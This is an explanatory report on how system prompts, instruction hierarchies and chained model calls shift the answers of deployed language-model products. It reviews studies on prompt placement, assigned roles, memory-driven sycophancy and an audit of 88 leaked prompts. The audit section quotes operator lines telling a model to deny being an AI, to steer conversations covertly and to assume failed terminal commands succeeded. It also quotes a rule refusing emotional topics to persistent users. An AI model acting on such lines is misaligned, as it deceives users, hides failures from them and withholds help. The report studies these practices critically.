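# How system prompts and multi-step chains bias deployed language-model applications

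## System prompts, chains of model calls, and what counts as bias

A large language model is a program that produces text in reply to text. Most people use one through a product that another company has built on it, such as a shop's support chat, a coding tool, or a clinic's message desk. That company rarely trains a model itself. It pays for access to someone else's, writes instructions that go in front of every conversation, and often chains several calls to the model so that one call works on the output of another. Both the instructions and the chain of calls change the answers. The people who design them usually mean well, but the person reading an answer usually can't see the instructions or the chain that shaped it.

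A system prompt is the set of standing instructions written by the operator, the organisation that builds the product (some papers say "deployer" or "developer"). *AISPA* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), an audit of the prompts behind 88 commercial products, describes the system prompt as the main means of turning a general-purpose model into a specific product. The operator uses it to set the persona, the permitted topics, the tone, the handling of delicate requests and which goals take priority. It stays in force throughout the conversation, while each user message deals with an immediate request. *Position is Power* (Neumann, Zafar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a cooking assistant whose operator instructs the model to provide healthy recipes. When a user asks what to cook, the model suggests something health-conscious, even though the user never mentioned health.

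The model receives one list of messages, each labeled with its source. The application attaches the labels, and the model's developer trains the model to give some labels more weight than others.

### The order of authority

A model can receive instructions from the company that developed it, the operator, and the user. Anthropic names these three as the parties whose wishes its Claude models have to weigh. OpenAI's Model Spec (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, divides instructions into five levels. Root rules come only from the Spec, and nobody can override them. Below them, in descending order of authority, are OpenAI's own system-level rules, the operator's instructions, the user's instructions, and guidelines that even a hint from context can override. For example, a request to talk like a pirate is enough to lift the guideline against swearing.

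In OpenAI's document, a "system message" comes only from OpenAI, and the operator's text goes in a "developer message". Most other writers call the operator's text a system prompt, however the message is labeled.

When instructions conflict, OpenAI wants the model to collect every instruction in the conversation, give each one the rank of the message that contains it, and drop any that conflict with a higher-ranking instruction or that a later message of the same rank replaces. If a user of the cooking assistant asks for something deep-fried, the operator's rule should therefore override the request. Quoted documents, the results of tools such as a web search, and the model's own earlier replies have no rank. The model should treat them as information and ignore any instructions inside them, unless an instruction that does have a rank gives them authority.

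Much of the Spec consists of defaults that operators have wide room to change. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can override, while looser cues can change tone and style. An operator can therefore use an explicit instruction to steer even the point of view of the answers, within the hard safety limits. OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values in October 2026, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the order of authority "fundamentally unchanged". According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI says that it sets boundaries, developers direct applications inside them, and users direct the work subject to both.

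All of this describes what the developer trains towards, which models only partly achieve. On test scenarios that accompanied the March 2026 article, OpenAI measured compliance with the whole Spec at 72% for GPT-4o, an older model, and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures cover everything from tone to safety, so they are only a loose guide to how often models follow the ranking itself. *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* (Constantin, 2026) reports that at the October revision the company still conceded that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the document. Neumann and colleagues also point to earlier studies in which models had trouble following complicated constraints, particularly in long dialogues. Operators therefore have to test a system prompt to find out how it affects the answers.

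### Who sees the instructions

Users typically see only their own messages and the replies. According to OpenAI, they may not know that an operator's instructions exist, and operators may not know about messages that OpenAI has inserted above theirs. In a long ChatGPT conversation, the software may cut older messages to make room, and the user may not notice which ones are gone. Memory features carry details from one conversation into the next, and settings let users describe their interests and preferences.

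Neumann and colleagues conclude that, depending on how a product is put together, "no single party is well-placed to understand the complete set of instructions". The developer's or cloud host's servers receive the full text every time, but that does not mean anyone reviews it, and a model developer does not necessarily know what each product is for. The operator knows the purpose but does not have the top layer of instructions. The user, who bears the consequences, has the least information.

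Asking the model does not solve this problem. Neumann and colleagues cite a template that Microsoft suggests to operators on its Azure service. The template instructs the model to decline politely if anyone asks about its rules. Because some models have such instructions, a model's account of its own prompt is poor evidence of what the prompt does or doesn't contain.

Operators have legitimate reasons to keep their system prompts secret. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that publishing a prompt helps people who want to manipulate the product, and that the prompt may contain design work a competitor would like to copy. Anthropic does publish the core prompts of its own consumer apps, on a page headed *System Prompts*, but the page doesn't cover the far larger number of products that other companies build on its models.

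### Chains, steps and hand-offs

A chain is a sequence of model calls in which a later call uses the output of an earlier one. Each call is a step, with its own prompt, input and output. A hand-off is the point where one step's output becomes the next step's input. In a short chain, one call might draft an answer and another check it. Longer chains plan a task, search for documents, act, look at the result and repeat the process.

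Operators split work into several calls for ordinary engineering reasons. A short prompt with one job is easier to write and test than a long prompt with six. A cheap model can extract the facts and leave the judgement to an expensive one. Conventional software can run between two calls to look up a record, reject a malformed list or send a case to a person. That software needs output in a fixed format, which a step with one narrow task produces more reliably. The drawback is that a later step has only the context that earlier steps passed on.

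*Uncertainty Propagation in LLM-Based Systems* (Xia, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an employee who asks an office assistant whether a contractor can have an exception for a laptop purchase. The system fetches passages from company policy that cover employees well but barely cover contractors. Software records the thin coverage and uses that record to decide whether to search again or let the model draft an answer. If support for the draft stays weak, the employee eventually sees a warning. By then, the same doubt has been a coverage figure, a trigger for a software rule and a sentence for a human reader. Its form, scope, recipient and use can change at each hand-off.

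Xia and colleagues use the term "uncertainty signal" for anything that a later step or person treats as evidence of doubt, such as a probability, a checker's score or a "possibly" in the text. Such a signal is useful only to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning that the stated confidence matches how often the answer is right. If a step gives 80% confidence to each of a hundred answers, about eighty should be correct.

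An invented example illustrates the arithmetic of chains. A clinic runs a patient message service that uses four model calls in a row and handles 1,000 messages a week. Each message gets an urgency rating from 1 to 5, and a 4 or 5 puts the patient on the list for a same-day call from a nurse. One patient writes that her chest has felt tight since yesterday, probably from lifting boxes, and that she took two of her husband's tablets, maybe three.

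| Step | Input | Output for this patient |
|---|---|---|
| Extract facts | The patient's message | Chest tightness; since yesterday; lifted boxes; took 2 tablets |
| Summarise | The list of facts | Chest tightness since yesterday after lifting boxes |
| Rate urgency | The summary | 3 |
| Draft a reply | The summary and the rating | Advice to rest and to book a routine appointment |

Only the extraction step receives the patient's own words. The text that reaches the rating step no longer includes "probably" or any mention of the tablets, although each step more or less followed its prompt. A nurse who read the original message would want to know what the tablets were.

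### Bias against a stated reference

Bias, in the sense that matters for testing, is a systematic shift of outputs in one direction relative to a stated reference. For outputs that can be put as numbers,

B = (1/n) × Σ (yᵢ − rᵢ)

where yᵢ is the output for case i, averaged over repeated runs, rᵢ is the reference value for that case, and n is the number of cases. Everything hangs on the choice of r. It can be an expert's answer, or the answer the same system gives without the instruction under test, or the answer it gives for an otherwise identical person from another group.

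Suppose nurses at the invented clinic read all 1,000 original messages and pick 100 patients for a same-day call, while the service picks 80. Relative to the nurses, the service has a bias of minus two percentage points. The operator then adds an instruction to the rating step's prompt to choose the higher rating when in doubt, and the service picks 130. The instruction has shifted the service by plus five points relative to its earlier version, and the bias relative to the nurses has gone from minus two points to plus three. Reporting only that "the prompt introduced a five-point bias" is correct relative to the earlier version, but it leaves out the comparison with the nurses, which is the one most patients would care about.

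Random variation differs from bias. A model usually picks each word by a weighted draw from the likely candidates, so the same message can get a rating of 3 on one run and 4 on the next. Averaging over more runs reduces this variation (four times as many runs halve it) but leaves bias unchanged. Repetition is therefore the simplest way to tell the two apart, and a single striking pair of answers, one with an instruction and one without, proves very little.

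An error is one wrong output. If the extraction step once records the husband's tablets as the patient's own, that single error doesn't show a bias in either direction. If the step leaves out medicines whenever patients mention them in passing, its errors all fall on the same side, so it is also biased. A service can also make many errors and have no overall bias. Suppose the clinic softens its cautious line until the service picks out exactly 100 patients, the same number as the nurses. Suppose also that 800 of the week's messages come from patients writing in their first language and 200 from patients writing in a second. The nurses chose 80 from the first group and 20 from the second, a tenth of each, and the service chose 90 and 10. The overall bias is zero, but at least 20 individual decisions are wrong, and patients writing in a second language get half the calls they should.

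That last shortfall is an allocative bias, a bias in who receives a resource or a decision. Neumann and colleagues, whose experiment moved demographic facts between the system prompt and the user's message, distinguish it from representational bias, which is bias in how a system describes groups of people, including stereotypes. They link the two because a skewed description can later affect who gets what. In a chain, this can happen when one step uses a description written by an earlier one. If the clinic's summarising step wrote "anxious" more often about women than about men with the same symptoms, that would be representational bias at the second step. If the rating step then gave lower urgency to patients described as anxious, the result would be allocative bias at the third step, and a reviewer who inspected only the ratings would have trouble finding where it began.

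Operators write system prompts to shift outputs, so a shift is not in itself a fault. An instruction that keeps the clinic's service to medical matters narrows its answers, as the clinic intends. But when a patient writes that she has stopped her tablets because she cannot afford them, the same instruction may remove the only part of the reply she could have used. A cautious tone can have a similar effect. Following the advice "See a doctor if you are worried" costs little for someone who lives near the clinic, but a day's wages for someone who lives three hours away. Whether the effect counts as bias depends on whose purpose it is judged against, and OpenAI says outright that users' goals may not align with the operator's.

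OpenAI gives operators broad latitude and trusts that those who are too restrictive will lose customers in an open market. This argument is somewhat persuasive where people can compare products and leave. It is weaker where users cannot see the operator's instructions and have no second answer for comparison, and weaker still in a clinic, where the patient did not choose the software.

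## Whether a fact's place in the prompt changes the answer

An operator can use the system prompt to tell the model about a user. A bank might include a customer's age, and a clinic might include a list of a patient's conditions. The user could also type the same fact into the chat. Neumann and colleagues compared the two placements and concluded that the choice matters, because in most of the models they tested, answers depended more on who the user was when the system prompt supplied that information. This conclusion calls for caution, since their two versions of the prompt differed in more than where the fact appeared.

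The researchers tested six commercial models from 2024, a flagship and a cheaper version from each of three companies: Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B. They drew up 50 descriptors for the users' identities, including "Hispanic", "Libertarian", "Union Leader" and "Mental Health Condition". Most are kinds of personal data that EU law protects most strictly, such as ethnicity, political opinion, religion, union membership, health and sexual orientation.

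### Five ways to tell the model who is asking

Every run used one of five openings. Words in curly brackets are blanks.

| Condition | System prompt | Start of the user's message |
|---|---|---|
| Default | "You are a helpful assistant." | Nothing about the user |
| Explicit, system | "You are talking to {persona}." plus the identity instruction | Nothing about the user |
| Explicit, user | Same as the default | "I am {persona}." |
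| Implicit, system | "You are talking to a person that likes {like}", then a habit, a value and the identity instruction | Nothing about the user |
| Implicit, user | Same as the default | "I am a person that likes {like}, frequently {does}, and {values or celebrates}." |

Only the two system conditions include the identity instruction to answer questions "in a way that stays true to the nature of this identity".

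The implicit versions hint at an identity without naming it. For a unionised worker, the hints filling the blanks were labour history podcasts, attending union meetings and collective bargaining rights. GPT-4o suggested the hints, and the researchers sent back any they considered harmful or too stereotyped.

### How far the descriptions varied

In the first experiment, each model wrote 200 words about each of the 50 groups for each of the 50 audiences, or 2,500 descriptions per condition. A sentiment classifier, a small language model from a project on sorting tweets, then scored how negative each description was. Write sᵢⱼ for the score when the audience is i and the text describes group j. The measure for one described group is the range across audiences:

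Bⱼ = maxᵢ sᵢⱼ − minᵢ sᵢⱼ

The bias of a condition is the mean of Bⱼ over all 50 described groups, and the effect of placement is the difference between two such means:

ΔBias = Bias(system) − Bias(user)

Suppose that when the system prompt names the audience, the texts about centrists score 0.10 for the kindest audience and 0.70 for the harshest, a range of 0.60. If the range is 0.25 when the same people introduce themselves in the chat, the difference between the two ranges is 0.35 for centrists. A positive ΔBias means that descriptions depended more on the audience when the system prompt named it.

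The range does not show direction, though, because it widens whether one audience gets an unusually harsh text or an unusually flattering one. It also depends on only two scores out of 50, so a single odd description can determine its size.

The differences for explicit identities were:

| Company | Cheaper model | Flagship model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | −0.003 | 0.127 |
| Anthropic | 0.227 | 0.335 |
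| Google | 0.062 | 0.197 |

Placement has practically no effect on GPT-4o mini. The other five models show a positive difference between system and user placement, and in each pair the difference is larger for the flagship. With implicit cues, the differences were smaller for both Claude models (0.109 for Haiku and 0.166 for Sonnet) and both Gemini models (−0.041 for Flash-8B and 0.042 for Pro), and GPT-4o and Gemini Flash-8B were exceptions to the general pattern. Neumann and colleagues read the flagship results as a trend with model size, but three pairs are weak evidence for a trend. Their error bars show how much the described groups differed from one another, and do not test whether the gap between system and user placement is statistically reliable.

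The responses are more striking than the averages. When the system prompt identified the user as a socialist, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote that centrists "serve to maintain the status quo". When it identified the user as a nationalist, the model wrote that centrists often "lack the courage and conviction" to stand up for the nation. When users gave the same information in the chat instead, both received much the same neutral description of centrists as people who borrow ideas from left and right. The first two answers look like sycophancy, a model's tendency to side with the user's apparent beliefs.

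Sentiment is only a proxy for representational bias, since an accurate paragraph about addiction contains many negative words and a flattering stereotype contains none. Sentiment classifiers also have their own biases. Neumann and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that comparing conditions partly removes the problem, because the same classifier scores both. That works as long as the two sets of texts are of the same kind. If one condition makes the model write in a partisan voice or a different dialect, the voice itself may affect the scores, and the comparison no longer cancels the classifier's bias.

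### Ranking four candidates

The second experiment looked for effects on decisions. It used 40 scenarios in eight areas, including loans, disaster relief, schooling and healthcare. In each scenario, the model had to rank four candidates by priority. Each candidate differed from a shared default profile in one respect. In the organ transplant scenario, candidate A had critical medical urgency, B had an excellent tissue match, C had been on the waiting list for a long time, and D had limited support after the operation.

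To compare rankings, the researchers used Kendall's tau, a measure of agreement between two orderings. It takes every pair of candidates and checks whether both rankings put the same one ahead. With C pairs in agreement, D pairs in disagreement and no ties,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

Identical rankings give 1 and exactly opposite ones give −1. (The researchers used a variant that also adjusts for ties.)

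When the system prompt identified the user as Black, Gemini 1.5 Pro ranked the transplant candidates A, C, B, D. When the user's own message gave the same identity, it ranked them A, B, C, D. The rankings disagree on only one of the six pairs, B and C, so Kendall's tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. When the identity was in the system prompt, the model also switched into an imitation of Black American speech, which nobody had requested and which many users would find more offensive than the change in ranking.

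Candidate A comes first in both lists, so the same person gets the organ if only one is available. If the model had swapped A and B instead, tau would still be 0.67, but a different person would get the organ. Tau gives a swap at the top the same weight as a swap at the bottom, so an average tau is a poor measure of how often a decision would change.

Explicit identities moved rankings further from the default when they were in the system prompt than in the user prompt in every model but Claude 3.5 Haiku, or five of the six. Implicit cues moved rankings further than explicit ones in every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In the smaller models, implicit cues also had more effect in the system prompt, but in the larger models they had more effect in the user prompt, so system text does not always have the larger effect. Neumann and colleagues suggest that developers may have optimised the larger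 models to process system prompts differently, but they could not inspect the models to check.

Two rankings can be equally far from the default and still differ from each other. If the default is A, B, C, D, then B, A, C, D and A, B, D, C each have a tau of 0.67 with it, but only 0.33 with one another. The researchers therefore also compared the system and user rankings directly, and found an average tau below 1 in every model. Their text contradicts a figure caption on whether larger models were more or less consistent in this task.

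A tau below 1 is weak evidence by itself, because rankings also vary at random from run to run. Neumann and colleagues set the temperature to zero, which makes a model always choose its most likely next word, but some variation remains even then. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, repeated an identical prompt under a similar setting with a different model. On questions the model got right only some of the time, 5.2% of the answers that were correct on the first run were wrong on the second. Repeating each condition of the ranking experiment would have shown how much disagreement to expect when nothing changes. Missing data is not a problem, because even in the worst case only 21 of 2,000 rankings were incomplete.

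Another problem with calling the result allocative bias is that the experiment assigns an ethnicity, religion or politics only to the person asking, not to the candidates. It therefore measures whether advice about the same four candidates depends on who asks for it, which would matter if, say, Christian and Muslim loan officers received different rankings. It does not measure whether Christian or Muslim applicants get fewer loans, so Neumann and colleagues go too far when they write of effects on "resource allocation decisions about these groups".

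### Placement and instruction changed together

The bigger problem lies in the table of prompts. The explicit system condition told the model who the user was and also told it to answer in a way true to that identity. The explicit user condition said only "I am {persona}". Moving from one to the other changes the place of the fact and adds an instruction to use it. It also removes the line about being a helpful assistant and turns "I am" into "You are talking to". Leaving those last two changes aside,

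observed difference = effect of place + effect of instruction + interaction

where the interaction is any extra effect of having both at once. The experiment has one equation and three unknowns.

Separating the effect of the fact's place from the effect of the instruction takes four versions of the prompt: the fact in the system prompt with and without the instruction, and the fact in the user's message with and without it. The fact's wording, its distance from the question, and the rest of the prompt should be the same in all four. Neumann and colleagues ran only two of the four versions.

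The instruction could plausibly explain much of the difference in the descriptions. If a model is told to stay true to a socialist's identity and writes a socialist critique of centrists, it has roughly followed the prompt. In some replies, the model went further and took the user's identity as its own, with openings like "As someone living with a chronic condition, I understand". This was most noticeable in Gemini Flash-8B and Claude Haiku, and the wording of the instruction seems likely to encourage the mistake. The apparent trend with size also fits this explanation, since larger models tend to follow instructions better.

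However, the instruction cannot explain everything. The implicit system condition also included it, yet larger models changed their rankings more when the hints came from the user without that instruction. The safest reading is that the experiment tested the instruction and the fact's placement together. The results are relevant to prompts that describe the user and ask for tailored answers, which operators do write, but they are not good evidence that moving a fact alone into the system prompt makes answers more biased.

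### Placement tests on newer models

Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on models from 2025 or 2026, either in its original form or with the missing combinations. Several studies have moved other kinds of text between the system prompt and the user's message, with mixed results.

The cleanest of these experiments comes from Ni, who used Qwen3.5-27B, a model that anyone can download. The model answered 300 multiple-choice questions that it had got right every time in screening, and its error rate was about 1%. Ni then added a short note stating that a wrong option was correct. The note went at the end of the system message, at the top of the user's message, or after the answer options. Moving the note from the end of the system message to the top of the user's message changes its label from system to user but keeps it just before the question.

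The note misled the model slightly less often in the system message than in the user message, by 3.4 percentage points when it stood alone and by 5.6 when a persuasive false argument followed it. Its position relative to the question had a much larger effect. Moving the note alone from before the question to after the options raised the error rate by 7.8 points, while moving the note and its argument together lowered it by 27.3. Many comparisons between system prompts and user messages also move the text relative to the question, so they may mostly measure position. The experiment on identities largely avoids this problem because the user's identity came before the question in both versions.

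These results make it somewhat less likely that the label alone has a large effect, but they come from one model and concern false advice. Models differ widely in how readily they accept such advice. In a study Ni cites, a note from a "verified source" overturned 45% of this model's correct answers but under 1% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's.

Lists of rules show how much the direction can vary. Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, gave five models up to 160 rules for a short essay, such as words to include or avoid, and had software check each rule. The identical list stood either in the system prompt or at the start of the user's message. At 160 rules, moving the list to the user's message had the following effect on the share of rules each model obeyed:

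| Model | Change, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +6.6 |
| Qwen 35B | +5.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | No detectable change |
| Qwen 27B | −1.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | −8.7 |

Ni knew of no earlier study that had separated the effect of a text's label from the effect of its position while keeping the text the same. Eliav's test, from three months earlier, comes close for instructions, but its system prompt was empty in one version and full in the other.

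Tests on speech models and agents also disagree. In *Style Amnesia* (2025), most of the speech models tested followed an instruction about speaking style less well when it was in the system message than when it was in the user's message. When the instruction was to sound sad, moving it to the system message cut performance by roughly 30% for GPT-4o and 50% for GPT-4o mini. *SCOPE* (2025) reports the opposite result for an agent, a model that uses tools to work through a task in many steps. The agent solved 46% of tasks with its guidelines in the system prompt and 41% with them in the user's message.

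It is unclear why a fact's place in the prompt should matter. The order of authority helps to explain what happens when instructions conflict, but "the user is a Christian" is a fact, not an instruction, so that order does not settle how much weight it should have. *SCOPE* suggests that system text works as background guidance and leaves an agent free to explore, while the same text from the user makes the agent comply too strictly and stop early. The paper's counts fit that idea, since more tasks reached the step limit in the system version (227 against 130). However, the paper did not test this explanation directly, and it would not explain the speech results.

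### Profiles and stored memory

Memory features and profile settings can now put the same facts into the prompt that an operator would otherwise write by hand after "You are talking to". *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of how personalised chatbots affect people over time, included its prompts, which have places for the user's survey answers and a summary of past conversations. If either is filled in, the prompt also tells the model to use that information to tailor its replies. The experiment on identities likewise combined the fact with an instruction to use it. This makes the effect of placement harder to isolate in that experiment, but it also makes the experiment more like a real product.

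Models from 2025 and 2026 still respond to personal information in the prompt. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) measured how often 14 models endorsed claims they should have corrected or qualified. Placing a matching user profile directly before the message raised that rate by almost 7 percentage points. A past conversation that revealed a person's traits also raised it, even when the conversation was someone else's. A long stretch of neutral analysis lowered it slightly, so extra text alone does not explain the increases.

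Emotional details have a similar effect. Li, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses*, took Reddit posts in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. Seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, first judged the behaviour as if it were a stranger's, then replied as if the user had written the post. Even without emotional information, 28% to 46% of the critical judgements disappeared from the replies. The researchers then added the user's recent mood, either in the system prompt, as a memory feature might, or through an earlier exchange in the chat. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, this raised sycophancy by another 17 to 25 points. Across the models, loneliness and distress had the largest effects. A clinic whose software stores "patient has been distressed lately" could therefore send softer replies to patients who need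 frank advice.

That comparison of routes doesn't isolate placement either, because the chat version included a reply from the model as well as the user's disclosure. Kunkel, Hartwig and colleagues (2026) did not vary placement in *Greener Than Humans?*, but they measured how far an opening such as "I am the CFO of a large corporation" moved answers to a German survey on environmental attitudes. They plotted the answers on two 0-to-10 scales, one for feelings about the environment and one for beliefs. Across six professional roles, the average shift ranged from 0.74 points for GPT-5.2 to 1.93 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. They point out that custom instructions and session memory can supply the same kind of personal context without the user intending it.

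Some of these shifts are what the user needs. A pregnant patient should get different advice about medicines, and a profile that records the pregnancy makes the answer safer. The same profile might record the patient's religion, which should not affect how urgent the model judges her chest pain to be. *Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) points out that when a profile skews an answer, users may attribute the effect to the model itself.

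How a fact is conveyed matters as well as where it appears in the prompt. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (2026) compared several ways of conveying race and gender: a memory-style line such as "[MEMORY: User is a Black male]", a first name, a dialect, and a history of earlier chats. The conclusions about bias differed depending on which was used. An operator that finds no bias when a stored profile states a user's race cannot assume the same result when the model infers race from a name or writing style.

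## What operators' instructions contain and how they shift answers

A system prompt may hold a few facts about the user, but most of it is instructions for how the model should behave. Operators rarely publish these instructions, so the best evidence of their contents comes largely from leaks. Lin and colleagues audited 88 products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and the coding tool Cursor, and labeled individual sentences in their prompts according to whether they protect users or work against them.

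### What the audit found in 88 prompts

The labels cover eight dimensions: openness about being an AI, truthfulness, privacy, safe use of tools, the user's freedom from manipulation, handling of unsafe requests, prevention of harm, and fairness. A sentence can count as protective or problematic on each dimension it concerns, and most concern only one. The reviewers left out core product logic, the instructions a product could not work without. For example, they would skip an instruction to store the user's preferences but count a clause that forbids storing private details.

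Labeling took three rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed candidate labels and was told to include doubtful cases. Six trained annotators then removed labels that the text did not support and added any that the model had missed. Three experts settled the remaining cases together. They kept a problematic label only if all three agreed, a stricter standard than for other labels, because a wrong accusation could hurt a product's reputation.

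The final count was 2,346 protective entries and 74 problematic ones. Of the 88 products, 87 had at least one protective instruction, but only 21 (23.9%) covered all eight dimensions, and 14 of those were general chatbots. Problematic instructions appeared in 34 products (38.6%), usually alongside many protective ones.

A typical protective line is "NEVER lie or make things up." Among the problematic lines, one product's prompt includes "NEVER say you are an AI language model or an assistant", and another has the model declare, "I cleverly steer the conversation in a new direction without the user asking." Some problematic lines look like ordinary engineering. One prompt instructs the model to "assume the terminal executed the command successfully and proceed" when a command doesn't produce the expected output. This keeps the work moving, but the user may never hear about a failed command.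 The experts set aside another 29 sentences as borderline, including "Never end or suggest ending the conversation."

Between 2024 and late 2025, the average prompt grew from about 9,000 characters to over 30,000, and the average number of protective entries rose from 15.0 to 38.4. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign that developers pay more attention to protecting users. However, length grew faster than protection, so protective entries per thousand characters fell from about 1.7 to under 1.3. The share of products with a problematic instruction was 67% in the first quarter of 2025, 19% in the third and 29% in the fourth. The 84 products are spread over five periods, so each share is based on about 17 products on average, and two products could account for the rise at the end of the year.

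The sample has other limits. Nobody can confirm that a leaked prompt matches the one in use today, and products with well-guarded prompts are probably missing. For 50 of the 88, the researchers found a version of the prompt in a second, independent collection, but only 22 of those pairs overlapped by more than 70%. None of the products is clinical software. Excluding core logic also removes some instructions that matter for bias, since a shop could argue that its assistant's purpose is to recommend the shop's own goods.

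Anthropic's products had the highest average, at 62.3 protective entries, but longer prompts tend to score higher on such a count. More importantly, a model may not behave as instructed, so measuring an instruction's effect requires an experiment.

### Assigned roles

Many system prompts open by giving the model a role, such as a patient tutor or an experienced pharmacist. Political questions are convenient for measuring how a role affects answers, because researchers can score the answers from left to right. Two studies from 2026 did this and reported very different numbers.

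In *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs*, Fu, Meng and colleagues (2026) asked models to comment on 450 invented news items, each with evidence for both sides. In one part of the study, the system prompt gave five models a left-leaning, centrist or religious conservative role from a typology of American voters. The models also received a user's political identity, a user's opinion, both or neither. Three other models scored each response from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right).

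To compare the influences, the researchers calculated how much of the variance in scores each one explained:

η² = variance between the averages for each setting ÷ total variance

The role explained 24.9% of the variance in scores (η²) for DeepSeek-V3.1 and about 21% for both Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, more than the user's identity did for each model. For o4-mini, the role explained 11.2%, less than the user's identity did. For Mistral Small, the two explained nearly equal shares.

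A second calculation measured how far the user's identity or opinion moved a model from its starting point. Whether the model had a role explained at most 1.3% of the variation in that distance. Suppose a conservative role moves a model from 0 to +4, and a left-leaning user pulls it 3 points to the left. The model ends at +1 with the role and at −3 without it. The role changes where the model starts but not how far the user pulls it, so an operator can't count on a role to stop a model from siding with its users. However, the calculation only compared having a role with having none, and it ignored the direction of movement. If a role made a model easier to pull left and harder to pull right, the two effects could cancel out in this calculation.

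In *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes*, Bućan, Sočec and colleagues (2026) report that the system prompt explained 88% of the variance on an economic scale and 93% on a scale from progress to tradition, while the choice of model explained less than 3%. Seven models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.3, completed a 70-question political quiz ten times under each of 13 prompts, giving 63,700 answers. Twelve prompts described an ideological character in 70 to 250 words, and one described no character.

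| | Fu and colleagues | Bućan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Roles | Three types of voter | Twelve characters, from moderate to extreme, plus none |
| Task | A comment of up to 200 words | One of five levels of agreement with a statement |
| Variance explained by the role | 11% to 25% | 88% to 93% |
| Variance left unexplained | 58% to 66% | About 1% |

The bottom row suggests the most likely explanation. In the study of news items, most of the unexplained variance comes from differences between the items. Bućan and colleagues say only that their decomposition is "on valid responses", but each data point is almost certainly the score for a whole questionnaire, because individual answers to 70 different questions would be very unlikely to leave only 1% of the variance unexplained.

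An invented example shows how much this matters. Suppose two roles, used equally often, move a model's average answer 2 points to the left and 2 points to the right. The variance between roles is then 2² = 4. Answers also vary between questions, with a variance of 10, and between runs, with a variance of 2. Across individual answers, the role explains

4 ÷ (4 + 10 + 2) = 25%

Now average each run over the same 70 questions. Every average contains the same mix of questions, so the differences between them drop out, and the variation between runs shrinks to 2/70, or about 0.03. The role now explains

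4 ÷ (4 + 0.03) = 99%

The model behaves the same way in both calculations. More extreme roles also raise the share. If roles moved the average by 4 points instead of 2, the variance between roles would be 16, and the share across individual answers would rise from 25% to 57%. Bućan and colleagues acknowledge that their figure is high "partly by construction", because they picked characters to cover the whole ideological range.

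They also cite an audit by Sakhawat and colleagues in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variance. That audit kept the role fixed and varied the wording of the questions, so role could not explain any of the variance. *Clash of Languages* (2026), a study of how a prompt's language affects political neutrality, shows within a single dataset that such percentages depend on which variance the total includes. Language explained about 7% of the total variance, and 88% lay between prompts tested under the same conditions. If that 88% is left out of the total, language's share rises to about 62%.

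The size of the shift in points is more useful to an operator. The harshest authoritarian character lowered the seven models' average score from about 56 to about 6 on a 100-point scale from authority to liberty, and every model crossed the midpoint. Prompt length doesn't explain shifts this large. A neutral character description of similar length moved DeepSeek, the only model in that check, by 3.9 points on a combined measure, compared with an average of 37.8 points for four extreme characters.

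Roles can also shift answers on topics they don't cover. In a follow-up, Bućan and colleagues wrote four characters with views on economics and state authority but none on social tradition. Each model's score on tradition still varied by 32 to 62 points across the characters, and all seven models scored on the traditional side when playing the authoritarian free-marketeer.

Few operators would ask a model to act as a hardline authoritarian, but ordinary jobs also shift answers. Kunkel and colleagues' survey of environmental attitudes also gave the model itself six professional roles, using lines such as "You are a CFO". The average shift was 1.28 points for GPT-5.2, 1.68 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 2.03 for Grok 4.1, on the same pair of 0-to-10 scales as before. The environmental charity role raised all three models' scores, while the CFO role often lowered them somewhat. GPT-5.2 and Grok shifted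 more when the model had the role than when the user claimed it, and Claude shifted less.

A shift in stated attitudes need not produce an equally large shift in decisions. In *Navigating the digital spectrum*, Debevc, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) gave political roles to open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families and had them detect hate speech. The role had only a modest effect compared with the effects of model size and the group the text was about. An operator who worries about decisions should therefore test them directly, because a political quiz could exaggerate the problem.

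### Limits on length and scope

Claude Opus 4.7, a new model in Anthropic's coding assistant Claude Code, tended to write a lot. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company added a line to the system prompt telling the model to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final responses to 100 words or fewer, unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no loss of quality, so Anthropic had no particular reason to expect trouble when the line went live on April 16, 2026.

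Users were already complaining that the product had got worse. While investigating, Anthropic removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the line on April 20. The complaints are poor evidence about this line because they began in early March, and two unrelated changes, one of them a bug that deleted the model's earlier reasoning, were also affecting the product that spring. The 3% drop is better evidence, although it comes from a single test and Anthropic blames the line only "in combination with other prompt changes".

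Anthropic says that Opus 4.7's wordiness also makes it better at hard problems, which is a clue to the cause. The text a model writes between actions becomes part of the input for its next action, so a tight limit may remove intermediate work that the model needs. If so, the same could happen in a chain where an operator asks for brief output at each step.

Limiting topics can also remove help, as it could for the invented clinic's patient who could not afford her tablets. Lin and colleagues flagged a prompt with the rule "Never discuss sensitive, personal, or emotional topics", which also told the model to refuse persistent users and offer them no guidance or support. The audit recorded only the prompt's wording, so it does not show how often a model would follow such a rule in an emergency.

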